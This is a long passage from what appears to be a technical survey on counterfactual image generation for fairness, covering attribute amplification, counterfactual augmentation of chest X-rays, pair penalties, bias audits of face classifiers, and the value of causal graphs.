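Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, as the two rows for the hierarchical autoencoder show. Changing gender is now almost routine by this measure, but changing beards and baldness remains difficult. The highest score for baldness comes from generating a new person without using the original photograph.

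Vishnubhatla and colleagues prove that any two generators that always produce the requested attributes get the same effectiveness score, whatever else they do to the image. The LPIPS distance between the original and the counterfactual is supposed to show whether the person is still the same, but it can miss failures too. One of their models gave many people similar faces but scored normally on both measures.

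### Attribute amplification

A generator can also make the right change but exaggerate other attributes. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) found this in chest X-ray models fine-tuned against classifiers, and called it attribute amplification. For instance, changing a patient's sex might make an existing effusion more obvious. This contradicts the causal graph, in which sex has no effect on disease.

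They traced the problem to hard labels, which mark every attribute as fully present or fully absent. Suppose a patient has a slight effusion and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.7. When the generator changes the patient's sex, the hard label for effusion is still 1. Training then rewards the generator for exaggerating the effusion, because the loss falls from −ln(0.7), or 0.36, when the effusion looks the same to 0.01 when the classifier is 99% sure of it.

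The remedy is soft labels. For attributes that should not change, the target becomes the classifier's output on the original image, here 0.7. The loss is then 0.61 if the effusion keeps its original appearance and 1.39 if the classifier's probability rises to 0.99. Xia and colleagues report that soft labels substantially reduced amplification on a large X-ray dataset while the requested changes remained effective.

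Diffusion models can amplify attributes without any such fine-tuning. They often use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the requested attributes. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the attributes and once without, and combines the predictions:

ε = (1 − ω) · ε(without attributes) + ω · ε(with attributes)

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary prediction, and a higher value strengthens the attributes. In terms of probabilities, guidance favours images in proportion to

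p(x) · p(pa | x)^ω

Because pa contains all the attributes, guidance also amplifies those that should stay the same. Suppose two candidate images are equally good except that one shows effusion with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6. Without extra guidance, the model favours the clearer effusion by a factor of 1.5. With ω = 3, the factor is 1.5³, or about 3.4, even if the user only asked to change the patient's sex.

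Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, give each group of attributes its own strength:

p(x) · p(changed attributes | x)^ω₁ · p(unchanged attributes | x)^ω₂

To change sex, one could set the guidance strength ω₁ to 3 and leave ω₂ at 1. Users can adjust these strengths without retraining the model, but the model needs a separate numerical code for each attribute so that it can predict the noise with one group of attributes present and the others blank. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* reports fewer unintended changes and better reversibility on photographs and medical images.

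The formula assumes that the groups of attributes are independent given the image at every noise level, which is doubtful in a skewed dataset. Generation starts from nearly pure noise, which contains almost no information about the patient, so sex and effusion are as strongly correlated as in the training data. The correction may therefore be least accurate on the datasets where augmentation is most needed.

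Unintended changes can also occur without amplification. Xing and colleagues set ω to 1 for RadCF, so guidance did not amplify the change, but changing sex still appeared to alter the effusion status of 19% of images.

### What this does to a fairness audit

An audit that changes a patient's sex in an image is meaningful only if nothing else relevant to the diagnosis changes. Suppose a classifier detects fluid perfectly and ignores sex. If the generator adds or removes fluid in 10% of the images when it changes sex, the diagnosis will change in those images, and the classifier will look unfair even though it is fair.

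Amplification can also hide real unfairness. A classifier might measure the size of a shadow on the lung, add 0.5 if the patient is female, and report effusion if the total exceeds 1. A healthy man with a shadow of 0.8 gets a negative result. As a woman with the same shadow, he would score 1.3 and get a positive result, so the classifier is unfair to him. But if the generator changes his sex and also exaggerates his healthy status, shrinking the shadow to 0.2, the counterfactual scores 0.7. The diagnosis stays negative, and the audit misses the unfairness.

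The usual effectiveness score would not reveal this error, because the man's healthy label is still correct. Comparing the attribute classifier's probabilities before and after the change would help, since a shift from 0.7 to 0.99 doesn't change the predicted label. Auditors can also compare the counterfactual with the generator's reconstruction instead of the original image. This removes the effect of distortions that appear in every output, but not of those that appear only when the sex changes.

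### Checks by people

People can notice some errors that these scores miss, such as a face that now looks like a different person or make-up that appeared when the sex was changed. Researchers have therefore had people check some sets of counterfactual faces before using the images to test classifiers.

Checking generated medical images requires experts, and even they can check only part of the result. A radiologist can judge whether an effusion has grown or a rib has disappeared. But people mostly cannot tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, so they cannot confirm that a generator changed that attribute correctly. Reviewers who know which change the generator was supposed to make may also overlook other differences. Mixing generated and real images and asking reviewers to assess the diagnosis, without telling them which attribute had changed, could reduce this risk.

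Human review still can't settle the choice between Models 1 and 2. Both can produce a normal-looking heart when the patient's sex is changed, and a radiologist has no way to know which heart the patient would have had.

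## Training and auditing classifiers with counterfactual images

To weaken a link between sex and disease in a collection of X-rays, counterfactual augmentation takes three steps.

1. Generate a version of each X-ray with the patient's sex changed.
2. Give the new image the disease label of the original.
3. Train the classifier on the real and generated images together.

Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 1,000 men, 100 of them ill, and of 1,000 women, 900 of them ill. Guessing the diagnosis from sex alone would be right 90% of the time.

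| Group | Real images | Generated images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ill men | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Healthy women | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Ill women | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the combined set, half of each sex is ill, so sex no longer helps predict the label. The hospital could get the same balance without a generator by using each image of an ill man or a healthy woman nine times, but the classifier might then memorise those 200 patients. With the counterfactuals, it trains on 900 different cases of the disease in male bodies.

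Now suppose that the generator, which learned from the same skewed data, also alters the signs of disease in 20% of cases. Then 400 of the 2,000 generated images have the wrong label, which is 10% of the training set. Of these, 180 show men labelled ill who have no signs of disease, 180 show women labelled healthy who have them, 20 show men labelled healthy who look ill, and 20 show women labelled ill who look healthy.

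The labels are still perfectly balanced, so counting them would not reveal the problem. But among the images that look healthy, 180 of 1,160 men (15.5%) are labelled "ill", compared with 20 of 840 women (2.4%). A classifier that fits these data well will rate a man as more likely to be ill than a woman with the same signs, which reverses the original bias. It would still diagnose clear cases correctly but might get doubtful ones wrong. An error rate of 20% is realistic, since RadCF, the X-ray generator of Xing and colleagues, appeared to have about the same rate.

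### When the label can be copied

Copying the label assumes that changing a patient's sex would not have changed the disease. This holds in the X-ray graph used earlier, which has no arrow from sex to effusion, but not if the sensitive attribute causes the outcome. If being female raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 30% and never prevents it, only a third of the ill women would also have been ill as men. Copying the label "ill" would mislabel the counterfactual images of the other two thirds. A causal model avoids this by recomputing the disease before it generates the image, which gives the correct label.

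A developer who only wants a good diagnostic classifier can instead change sex while holding the disease at its actual value. The original label stays correct because the generator produces the image using that same disease value. These images are not counterfactuals under a change of sex alone, but they suit a classifier that should detect the disease regardless of its cause. This doesn't work for labels that describe something outside the image, such as whether the patient survived for five years.

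Copying also spreads existing mistakes. If doctors missed the disease in some women, the male versions of those women inherit the label "healthy".

The same issue arises with text. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that detect toxic online comments. They made counterfactuals by swapping identity words, such as "gay" for "straight". "That's so gay" is an insult on many forums, but "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier should not give the two comments the same label. The paper calls such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

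### The pair penalty

Garg and colleagues compared augmentation with a pair penalty, which punishes the classifier for giving different outputs to an example x and its counterfactual x′. Training minimises

ordinary loss + λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is the logit, the classifier's raw score before it becomes a probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Augmentation trains a classifier to label each version of an image correctly, but doesn't compare its predictions for the two versions. Suppose a classifier gives an ill patient a 0.9 probability of disease when the image shows a woman and 0.6 when it shows a man. Both diagnoses are correct, but the logits are 2.20 and 0.41, so the penalty on their difference is 1.79λ and training continues to push them together. The penalty doesn't need a label, but it is zero for a classifier that gives everyone the same score, so it is only useful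 alongside the ordinary loss.

Garg and colleagues used 160,000 Wikipedia comments and swapped 35 identity words during training. The table shows the average difference in predicted toxicity between short non-toxic comments and their counterfactuals, for those 35 words and for words held out of training. "Blindness" means replacing every identity word with the same placeholder.

| Method | Gap, training words | Gap, new words | Toxicity of "Some people are gay" |
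|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 |
| Pair penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 |

Augmentation barely reduced the gap, while the penalty almost eliminated it for the training words. Neither helped much with new words. Overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, but the classifier with the strongest penalty did worse than the ordinary one on test comments containing identity words. It misclassified 83 that the ordinary classifier had got right, and corrected only 20 of the ordinary classifier's errors. Of the 83, 27 had asymmetric counterfactuals, meaning that the comment was toxic because of the particular group it named.

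Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments. It didn't work because the network learned nearly identical internal representations for all the identity words and used them for toxic comments too.

In the earlier results on census data, a pair penalty also reduced the effect of sex on predictions much more than augmentation did.

For images, how well the penalty works depends heavily on the quality of the counterfactuals. If the generator removes signs of disease when it changes the patient's sex, penalising the difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and counterfactual images teaches it to ignore the disease.

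A wrong causal graph can also make the penalty miss real unfairness. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Zhang and Guo, 2023) gives an example in which race S affects education X₁, education affects salary, and salary affects the choice of car X₂. Changing S from 0 to 1 raises both X₁ and X₂ by 1, so the prediction w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + w₃S changes by w₁ + w₂ + w₃. A modeller who believes the car affects salary and race doesn't affect the car will generate counterfactuals with the car unchanged. The penalty is then proportional to |w₁ + w₃|. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the penalty is zero, although changing race actually changes the prediction by 0.5.

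### Contrastive training

Pairs can also shape the features that a network learns before it sees any disease labels. In contrastive training, an encoder learns to give similar codes to two versions of the same image and different codes to different images. The versions usually come from random cropping or changes in brightness. For two versions with codes zᵢ and zⱼ, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

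where sim measures the similarity of two codes, the sum runs over all the other images in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar codes from dissimilar ones.

Roschewitz and colleagues formed the pairs by matching each real X-ray or mammogram with its scanner counterfactual. The encoder has to ignore the scanner to give both versions similar codes. For comparison, they added the same counterfactuals to the training set as separate, unpaired images.

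In both pneumonia detection and breast density grading, pairing each scan with its counterfactual gave better results than adding the counterfactuals as separate images. This held on all the datasets and for most amounts of labelled data. Adding them separately helped only sometimes. The loss then didn't use the fact that a scan and its counterfactual showed the same breast, which may explain why plots of the mammogram codes still showed separate clusters for different scanners. With pairing, the only clearly separate cluster was of breasts with implants.

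*Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) extends the method from scanners to subgroups of patients. It advises developers to analyse their data for the likely cause of a disparity before choosing which variable to change. An encoder that learns to ignore the wrong variable may discard information it needs, such as age when age affects how a disease looks.

### Which factor to change

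Changing the disease instead of the sex can also balance the hospital's data. If the generator makes every healthy patient ill and every ill patient healthy, and the labels change to match, the totals in the first table stay the same. Reddy and colleagues analysed this choice for images in which a hidden common cause makes several factors correlate.

They began with a measure of confounding. For two factors Zᵢ and Zⱼ, they take the average of

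log [ p(zᵢ | zⱼ) / p(zᵢ | do(zⱼ)) ]

and add the same quantity with i and j exchanged. Each part is zero if observing one factor gives the same information about the other as setting it by force would. They assume that neither factor affects the other, so p(zᵢ | do(zⱼ)) is simply p(zᵢ). The total is then twice the mutual information, the amount that knowing one factor tells us about the other. For sex and disease in the hospital's data it is 0.74 (using natural logarithms), and after the rebalancing it is zero. Because the measure counts every association as confounding, it can't tell us whether the assumption holds.

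They proved that the measure is zero in images generated by intervening on the factor that determines the label, on the factors that correlate with it, or on both. They recommend intervening on the factor that determines the label. For example, a digit's colour, background and texture may all correlate with its shape, but changing the shape alone breaks all three correlations.

The proof applies only to the generated images, and mixing them with the real ones can bring back some of the correlation. If the hospital gave each generated patient a random sex instead of the opposite one, sex and disease would be independent among the generated images, but in the combined set, 30% of the men and 70% of the women would still be ill. Always choosing the opposite sex works better because it creates a reverse correlation that exactly cancels the original one.

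Changing the disease may also be harder in chest X-rays. RadCF often failed to change effusion, and each failure would leave an image with the wrong label.

Common augmentation methods that mix patches don't intervene on any of these factors. CutMix, for example, pastes a piece of one training image into another. If every 7 in the data is red, every piece of a 7 is red too, so shape and colour remain linked. Reddy and colleagues describe this as intervening on the image after its factors have been combined.

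*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) was an early attempt to change all the factors. It uses one network for an object's shape, one for its texture and one for the background, and a fourth component combines their outputs. To make unusual images, it draws a class label separately for each network, so one animal's shape can appear with another's texture on an unrelated background. A classifier trained on such images can learn to rely on shape. Like CausalGAN, the method starts from random noise, so its images are interventional rather than counterfactual. The three factors are also fixed in advance, so it is not obvious how to include a patient's sex.

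Reddy and colleagues compared the approaches on digits whose colour matched their shape about 95% of the time during training, and on CelebA photographs in which hair colour correlated with sex. The test digits had no such correlations. The table gives test accuracy.

| Training method | What it changes | Coloured digits | Digits on coloured backgrounds | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 69.8% | 50.1% | 91.2% |
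| Repeating the uncorrelated images | Nothing | 75.4% | 57.4% | 92.6% |
| CutMix | Finished image | 43.7% | 32.0% | 91.1% |
| AugMix (blends distorted copies) | Finished image | 73.0% | 54.1% | 91.1% |
| Counterfactual Generative Networks | All factors | 42.2% | 47.5% | 72.9% |
| CycleGAN | Correlated factors | 68.8% | 46.3% | 90.5% |
| Conditional adversarial network | Label factor | 61.3% | 41.0% | 90.8% |
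| Conditional diffusion model | Label factor | 80.3% | 73.8% | 94.7% |

The diffusion model did best, but the adversarial network, which changed the same factor, did worse than ordinary training. Generator quality therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of intervention. The AugMix results also fit the theory poorly, since AugMix improved accuracy on both sets of digits shown here without breaking the correlation.

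The generators that changed the label factor learned from the few training images without the correlation, so someone first had to identify those images. In another test, a classifier learned to recognise smiles from data in which most of the smiling people were women. Training on the uncorrelated photographs alone gave 88.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for augmentation with the diffusion model and 80.9% for ordinary training. If there are a few thousand real images of the rare combinations, discarding the excess images of the common combinations may work as well as generating new images.

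### ImageCFGen and the "attractive" classifier

Counterfactual images can also test an already trained classifier. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020; conference version 2022), Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma used one generator, ImageCFGen, both to measure bias and to reduce it.

ImageCFGen has a causal model of the attributes, an encoder E and a generator G. For an image x with attributes a, the counterfactual is

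G(E(x, a), a′)

where a′ contains the changed attributes and recomputed values for their descendants. A third network, the discriminator, sees an image together with a code and a set of attributes. It has to tell real images with codes from the encoder apart from generated images with the random codes that produced them. The encoder and generator learn to make the two kinds indistinguishable, which pushes the encoder towards codes that would regenerate the image.

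Dash and colleagues gave the generator a more powerful design, then froze the generator and trained the encoder further to reduce reconstruction errors. On Morpho-MNIST, their results were similar to those of Pawlowski and colleagues' 2020 autoencoder, with a larger error for thickness (0.41 against 0.25) and a smaller one for intensity (10.7 against 12.5). They also showed 66 people ten pairs of face images, each with a reconstruction and a counterfactual, and asked which image was edited. On average, people chose correctly for 5.15 of the 10 pairs, about what guessing would give.

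They then audited a classifier trained on CelebA's "attractive" label. They took 10,000 test photographs and changed the hair colour, skin tone or fringe. They compared each counterfactual with the reconstruction instead of the original photograph. The bias score is

P(label changes from 0 to 1) − P(label changes from 1 to 0)

where 1 means "attractive". It ranges from −1 to 1, and they treated values beyond 0.05 in either direction as significant.

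| Change to the image | Labels that changed | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 0.073 |
| Fringe | 10.6% | 0.005 |
| Mirror image | 7.3% | −0.009 |

When images were edited to show black hair and pale skin, about 94% of the labels that changed went from "not attractive" to "attractive". Black hair alone had little net effect, so most of the bias came from skin tone.

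Dash and colleagues offer a proof that a score of zero implies counterfactual fairness, but they confuse an average over the population with the prediction for each person. Adding a fringe changed 10.6% of the labels, yet the score was almost zero because the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled. Kusner and colleagues rejected averages for this reason when they defined counterfactual fairness. Subtracting one direction from the other still makes sense because some of the changes only reflect an unstable classifier. Even mirroring the image, which should make no difference, changed 7.3% of the labels. An auditor should report both the score and the share of labels that changed.

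To reduce the bias, they trained the classifier further with a pair penalty on the squared difference between the logits of the reconstruction and the counterfactual. The score fell to 0.032 for black hair and pale skin and to 0.012 for brown hair and pale skin, while accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.3%. However, the same generator supplied the counterfactuals for the penalty and the test, so the classifier may have learned only to ignore that generator's way of making skin pale. Accuracy is also an odd measure here, because the labels are people's opinions of who is attractive and may contain the same bias.

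Dash and colleagues chose not to vary CelebA's "Male" attribute, arguing that perceptions of gender are too inconsistent to support a causal graph free of social bias. They criticised the CausalGAN graph, in which gender affects smiling and narrow eyes. They did vary "Young", with arrows to grey hair, glasses and a receding hairline. Making people older gave a score of −0.136, and making them younger gave 0.087. They described the system as an early prototype unsuitable for deployment, because it needs an accurate causal graph and the generator could fail in unknown ways.

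### Auditing without generating images

Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, propose an audit that can run on every prediction without a generator. Besides the classifier F, it needs a second model S that predicts the sensitive attribute from the same input. The score for an input x is

|∇S(x)| · |∇F(x)|

The gradients show how strongly each feature of the input affects each model. The score multiplies the two effects for each feature and adds up the products, so it is high if the classifier relies on features that reveal the attribute. If the score rises far above its usual level, the system can pass the case to a person. The audit needs people's sensitive attributes only to train S.

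Maughan and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can raise false alarms because S learns correlations rather than causes. In the hospital's data, signs of disease predict sex, so a classifier that correctly relied on those signs would get a high score. Gradients also describe only small changes to the input, while changing a patient's sex may alter a whole X-ray. The method is therefore better suited to flagging cases for review than to establishing that a prediction was unfair.

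### When models learn from generated data repeatedly

Training on generated data can increase bias, even when the augmentation is meant to reduce it. A generator that produces a minority group slightly too rarely does little harm if it is used once, but the errors accumulate if each new generator learns from the previous one's output. If the group's share shrinks by a tenth in each round, it falls from 20% of the data to 7% after ten rounds.

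Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, simulated such chains. Each generator learned from its predecessor's images, and each classifier learned from labels the previous classifier had assigned. On CelebA, the minority group eventually disappeared from the generated images, and the classifiers' accuracy fell by 15%. The generated photographs became useless for training classifiers within one to five rounds, while images of simple coloured digits remained usable for about 15 rounds.

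Wyllie and colleagues detected this decline by testing on the original data. When they tested the classifiers against labels from the previous classifier in the chain, accuracy was close to 100% and the gap in equalised odds was close to zero, so an evaluation inside the loop would have missed the decline.

Using real data for half of the training set greatly slowed the decline. Selecting training batches with more equal numbers of examples from each combination of group and label did too, but it helped less when half of the data were already real.

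Bias does not grow in every such loop. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, kept the original images in the training set and added images from up to three recent generators. Over ten rounds with coloured digits, an initial colour bias did not grow much. On small photographs of everyday objects, classifiers trained from scratch generally became less accurate, but the gaps between subgroups shrank. Classifiers pretrained on other images lost accuracy faster, and more of them became less fair. A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement, because a gap can also shrink when a classifier becomes less accurate on the groups it used to classify well.

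*Data Feedback Loops* offers a partial explanation for these differences. It links the growth of bias to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. A model that reproduces the proportions in its data passes on the existing bias, while one that favours the most common cases increases it.

Language models can become less fair before their text gets noticeably worse. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), models trained repeatedly on their own text showed growing differences between demographic groups even when they got better at predicting text, so standard quality checks would not have caught the problem.

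Counterfactual augmentation is less prone to these loops if it happens only once, because each generated image starts from a real patient's image and usually keeps a label from a person or hospital record. The risk returns if a hospital adds the generated images to its archive and later trains a new generator on the whole archive. In the example at the start of this section, 10% of that archive would have wrong labels, and the new generator would learn from them. Permanently marking generated images would let developers exclude them from test sets and from the training data for later generators.

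## Whether the causal graph makes the added data better

Drawing a causal graph takes effort, and the graph may be wrong. A hospital that wants extra X-rays to weaken a link between sex and disease in its training data could skip the graph and use an ordinary conditional generator. Finding out what the graph contributes requires comparing images from generators that differ only in whether they use it.

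Ibrahim and colleagues, who built the skewed CheXpert samples, made this comparison in 2026 with three versions of their semi-supervised autoencoder. The versions differ in how changing one attribute affects the others.

- The fixed method keeps all the other attributes at their original values.
- The correlation method updates every related attribute, using the statistical associations in the data.
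- The causal method updates only the descendants of the changed attribute.

Their X-ray graph has arrows from age to effusion and lung volume, and from effusion to lung volume, because fluid compresses the lungs. To remove the fluid from a 75-year-old's X-ray, the fixed method specifies a chest without fluid whose lungs are still compressed. The correlation method expands the lungs but also tends to make the patient younger, since patients without effusion had an average age of 58.7, compared with 63.1 for those with it. The causal method expands the lungs and leaves the age unchanged.

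### Digits with known causes

Ibrahim and colleagues first used Morpho-MNIST, where they could write the true equations themselves. They created four datasets of coloured digits, each with a different causal graph, and trained all three versions on each. After changing one attribute, they measured the others in the new image and calculated how likely those values were under the true equations.

In the simplest graph, the digit affects the stroke colour and the background colour, and neither colour affects the other. The table gives log-likelihoods for that graph. Higher values are better, and an increase of 1 multiplies the likelihood by about 2.7.

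| Attribute changed | Attribute measured | Fixed | Correlation | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Stroke colour | −2.56 | −1.52 | −1.51 |
| Digit | Background colour | −2.55 | −1.75 | −1.72 |
| Stroke colour | Background colour | −1.15 | −2.12 | −1.14 |
| Background colour | Stroke colour | −1.04 | −2.72 | −1.04 |

When the digit changed, the fixed method left both colours at values typical of the old digit. When one colour changed, the correlation method inferred that the digit was probably different too, and altered the other colour to match. The causal method was best, or statistically tied for best, on all four graphs.

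The correlation method matched the causal-graph method whenever the changed attribute had no causes. This is expected in theory, because observing an attribute that has no causes or confounders gives the same information about its effects as intervening to set it.

These scores measure the range of values after an intervention, not whether each digit kept its own noise. A model that drew new noise for every image could score just as well, even though its images would not be counterfactuals of the originals.

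### When the graph is wrong

In another of the four datasets, stroke thickness affects brightness, which affects stroke colour. Ibrahim and colleagues kept these data but trained the causal version on a graph with the arrows reversed. Changing the thickness no longer changed the brightness, and changing the colour wrongly changed both brightness and thickness. For each change, the causal version did about as badly as the worse of the other two.

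The loss can be large. When thickness changed, the log-likelihood of the resulting brightness was −7.03 for the fixed method and −4.17 for the correlation method, so the likelihood was about 17 times lower for the fixed method. Ibrahim and colleagues advise that someone unsure of the graph may do better with the fixed or correlation method.

Reversing every arrow is an extreme mistake, and smaller mistakes may do less harm. On the pendulum images in *Causal-Adapter*, even a wrong graph gave better results than no graph. Without a graph, moving the light also tended to move the pendulum, and the error in the pendulum's angle was 0.183, compared with 0.040 for the wrong graph and 0.035 for the right one.

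The scores were less informative on brain scans. The error in ventricle volume after a change in brain volume was 0.028 with no graph, 0.032 with a wrong graph and 0.030 with the right one. But the ventricles rarely changed in the images made without a graph, though they should have.

Neither paper trained a classifier on images from a wrong graph, so it is unclear how much such errors would affect a diagnosis.

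### Breaking the link between sex and effusion

For the main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues trained the three generators on skewed CheXpert samples. They generated one image for every training image, with the link between sex and effusion reversed, and trained a classifier on both the real and generated images. They tested the classifier on patients from the original collection.

They made the new images either by generating counterfactuals of the training images or by sampling from random codes, without starting from a real patient. They also hid some of the labels, leaving as few as 1%.

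The table gives the classifier's AUC, averaged over four bias levels from 0.5 (no link) to 0.95. "CF" means counterfactuals and "New" means newly sampled images. The last row averages all 21 settings, including one with total bias.

| Labels available | No added images | CF, fixed | CF, correlation | CF, causal | New, fixed | New, correlation | New, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.2 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.4 |
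| 20% | 81.7 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| 10% | 80.4 | 81.2 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| 5% | 78.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 82.4 |
| 1% | 75.4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| All settings | 78.90 | 79.79 | 81.54 | 81.67 | 80.65 | 82.15 | 82.33 |

Adding generated images helped on average. The causal method had the highest overall score for both counterfactuals and new images, but it led the correlation method by only 0.13 and 0.18 points respectively. Leaving out total bias, it won 20 of 40 setting-by-setting comparisons with the correlation method. The direction of the arrows in the causal graph therefore made no visible difference to accuracy.

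Both methods did better than the fixed method, mainly when labels were missing. The three scored within about a point of each other with full labels, but the causal method scored roughly two to three points higher than the fixed method with fewer labels.

This pattern suggests that much of the benefit came from filling in missing labels. The correlation and causal methods both use learned relationships between attributes to infer a missing value, such as effusion from age and lung volume, while the fixed method infers it from the image alone. Ibrahim and colleagues also suspect that the extra information from age and lung volume was the main reason for the improvement. The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from the benefit of more faithful interventions.

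The graph was also poorly suited to correcting this bias, because it has no arrows between sex and the other three attributes. Changing a patient's sex would have left those attributes the same under all three methods. The researchers changed the effusion instead, so with full labels, the causal and fixed counterfactuals differed only in their target lung volume. A graph that included the causes of the bias might make more difference.

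With total bias, no method raised the AUC above 52.7, compared with 50.3 without added images. The generators' training data contained no ill men or healthy women, so nothing in it separated the signs of disease from the signs of sex. A graph of the attributes cannot supply this information, because it doesn't specify which pixels each attribute affects.

The generated images had other faults. When Ibrahim and colleagues changed lung volume, effusion status also changed in about 30% of images from the fixed and causal methods, which should have preserved it, and in 56% of images from the correlation method.

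### Realism and diversity

Newly sampled images gave better classifiers on average than counterfactuals. New images were usually better when there were fewer labels, but with full labels, counterfactuals were better for the correlation and causal methods.

Ibrahim and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between realism and diversity. A counterfactual starts from a real X-ray and keeps most of its anatomy, so it tends to look realistic. But it only modifies a patient already in the training set, so when few labelled patients are available, the counterfactuals are all variations on the same few chests. Sampling can produce any number of new chests, but the images are of lower quality.

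To check this, they passed the images through a network trained on chest X-rays and compared the resulting codes. With 1% of the labels, FID scores (lower is better) were 1.7 to 2.2 for counterfactuals and 2.3 to 3.3 for new images. The codes of new images were more spread out, especially when labels were scarce.

Realism was a poor predictor of usefulness here. With 1% of the labels, new images from the causal method were the least realistic of the six sets by FID, but they gave the best classifier. Causal counterfactuals were the most realistic set, but their AUC was almost two points lower than the best classifier's.

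Sampling new images involves no abduction, so these gains did not require counterfactuals of individual patients. This fits the earlier argument that augmentation may need only the right distribution of images across the population.

### Why correlation did least for the age gap

The direction of the arrows mattered more for fairness between age groups. Ibrahim and colleagues trained generators on skewed CheXpert data with 10% of the labels, then added generated images to balance effusion between the sexes. They tested the classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, the hospital collection used earlier, and measured the gap in AUC between the best and worst of five age groups.

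| Added images | AUC | Age gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 8.7 |
| Counterfactuals, fixed | 89.1 | 6.2 |
| Counterfactuals, correlation | 89.4 | 7.7 |
| Counterfactuals, causal | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| New images, fixed | 89.2 | 5.5 |
| New images, correlation | 89.0 | 7.0 |
| New images, causal | 89.2 | 5.2 |

Every method narrowed the age gap, but the correlation method narrowed it least, probably because it changes a patient's age when it changes the disease. The fixed and causal methods can turn an image of an 80-year-old with effusion into one of a healthy 80-year-old, and adding many such images makes age less predictive of disease. The correlation method tends to make patients younger when it removes effusion and older when it adds effusion, so its images repeat the link between age and disease.

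Their measurements of the generated images support this. When the correlation method changed effusion on CheXpert, the patient's apparent age shifted by 9.7 years on average, compared with 3.5 years with the fixed method and 3.8 with the causal one.

The fixed method used no graph, yet it narrowed the age gap about as much as the causal method did. The result is therefore evidence against updating causes by correlation, but it doesn't support the claim that a causal model is necessary. A causal method whose graph reversed the arrow between age and effusion would probably make the same mistake as the correlation method.

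The added images were meant to reduce the gap between the sexes, which was small from the start and fell from 0.021 to about 0.019 or 0.020 with every method. They had a larger effect on fairness across ages, although nobody had deliberately balanced the ages.

### Gains without a causal graph

Other medical studies show that generated images can improve fairness, but they don't measure what a causal graph adds. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, added images from diffusion models without a causal graph. They trained on 201,055 CheXpert images and tested five diagnoses on X-rays from another source. The average AUC rose by 5.2% in relative terms, and the gap between the sexes narrowed by 44.6%.

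The generator for these X-ray results took only the diagnosis as input, so the smaller gap did not come from deliberately balancing the sexes. The classifier may instead have learned better signs of disease from more varied examples. Ktena and colleagues warn that a poor or biased generator could worsen unfairness, for instance by always producing images of the same kind of patient for a rare combination of attributes.

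In *Generative Counterfactual Augmentation for Bias Mitigation*, Uwaeze, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) edited real patients' X-rays to change their apparent age and sex. They used an adversarial network and a simple classifier that finds the direction in the network's latent code associated with, say, being male. Moving an X-ray's code in that direction changes the patient's apparent sex, but this only edits the image and doesn't produce a causal counterfactual.

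They deliberately introduced underdiagnosis into some age and sex groups of a pneumonia dataset, then added the edited images. The difference between groups in the false-negative rate, the share of ill patients the classifier misses, fell by 9% on average and by at most 23%. The false-negative rate also fell on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. This is more reassuring than the smaller difference alone, which could also occur if edited images inherited wrong labels and spread missed diagnoses to other groups.

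How one uses the images can matter too. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Mahmoud Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) generated 40,000 chest CT slices with equal numbers for each combination of sex, age group and COVID-19 status. They scored classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

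| Training data | Average over sex and age groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic slices, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Mixing the synthetic slices with only 500 real ones made the classifier worse than training on the full real set. Training on the synthetic slices first and then on the real ones avoided this. Pretraining on synthetic slices with the original mix of patients gave scores about 0.12 lower than pretraining on balanced ones.

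However, the generator was trained on another 62,829 real slices, so the third classifier depended on far more than 585 real examples. The test images also appear to come largely from the same part of the dataset as the generator's training images. The generated slices may therefore have contained information about the test patients, which would exaggerate the gain.

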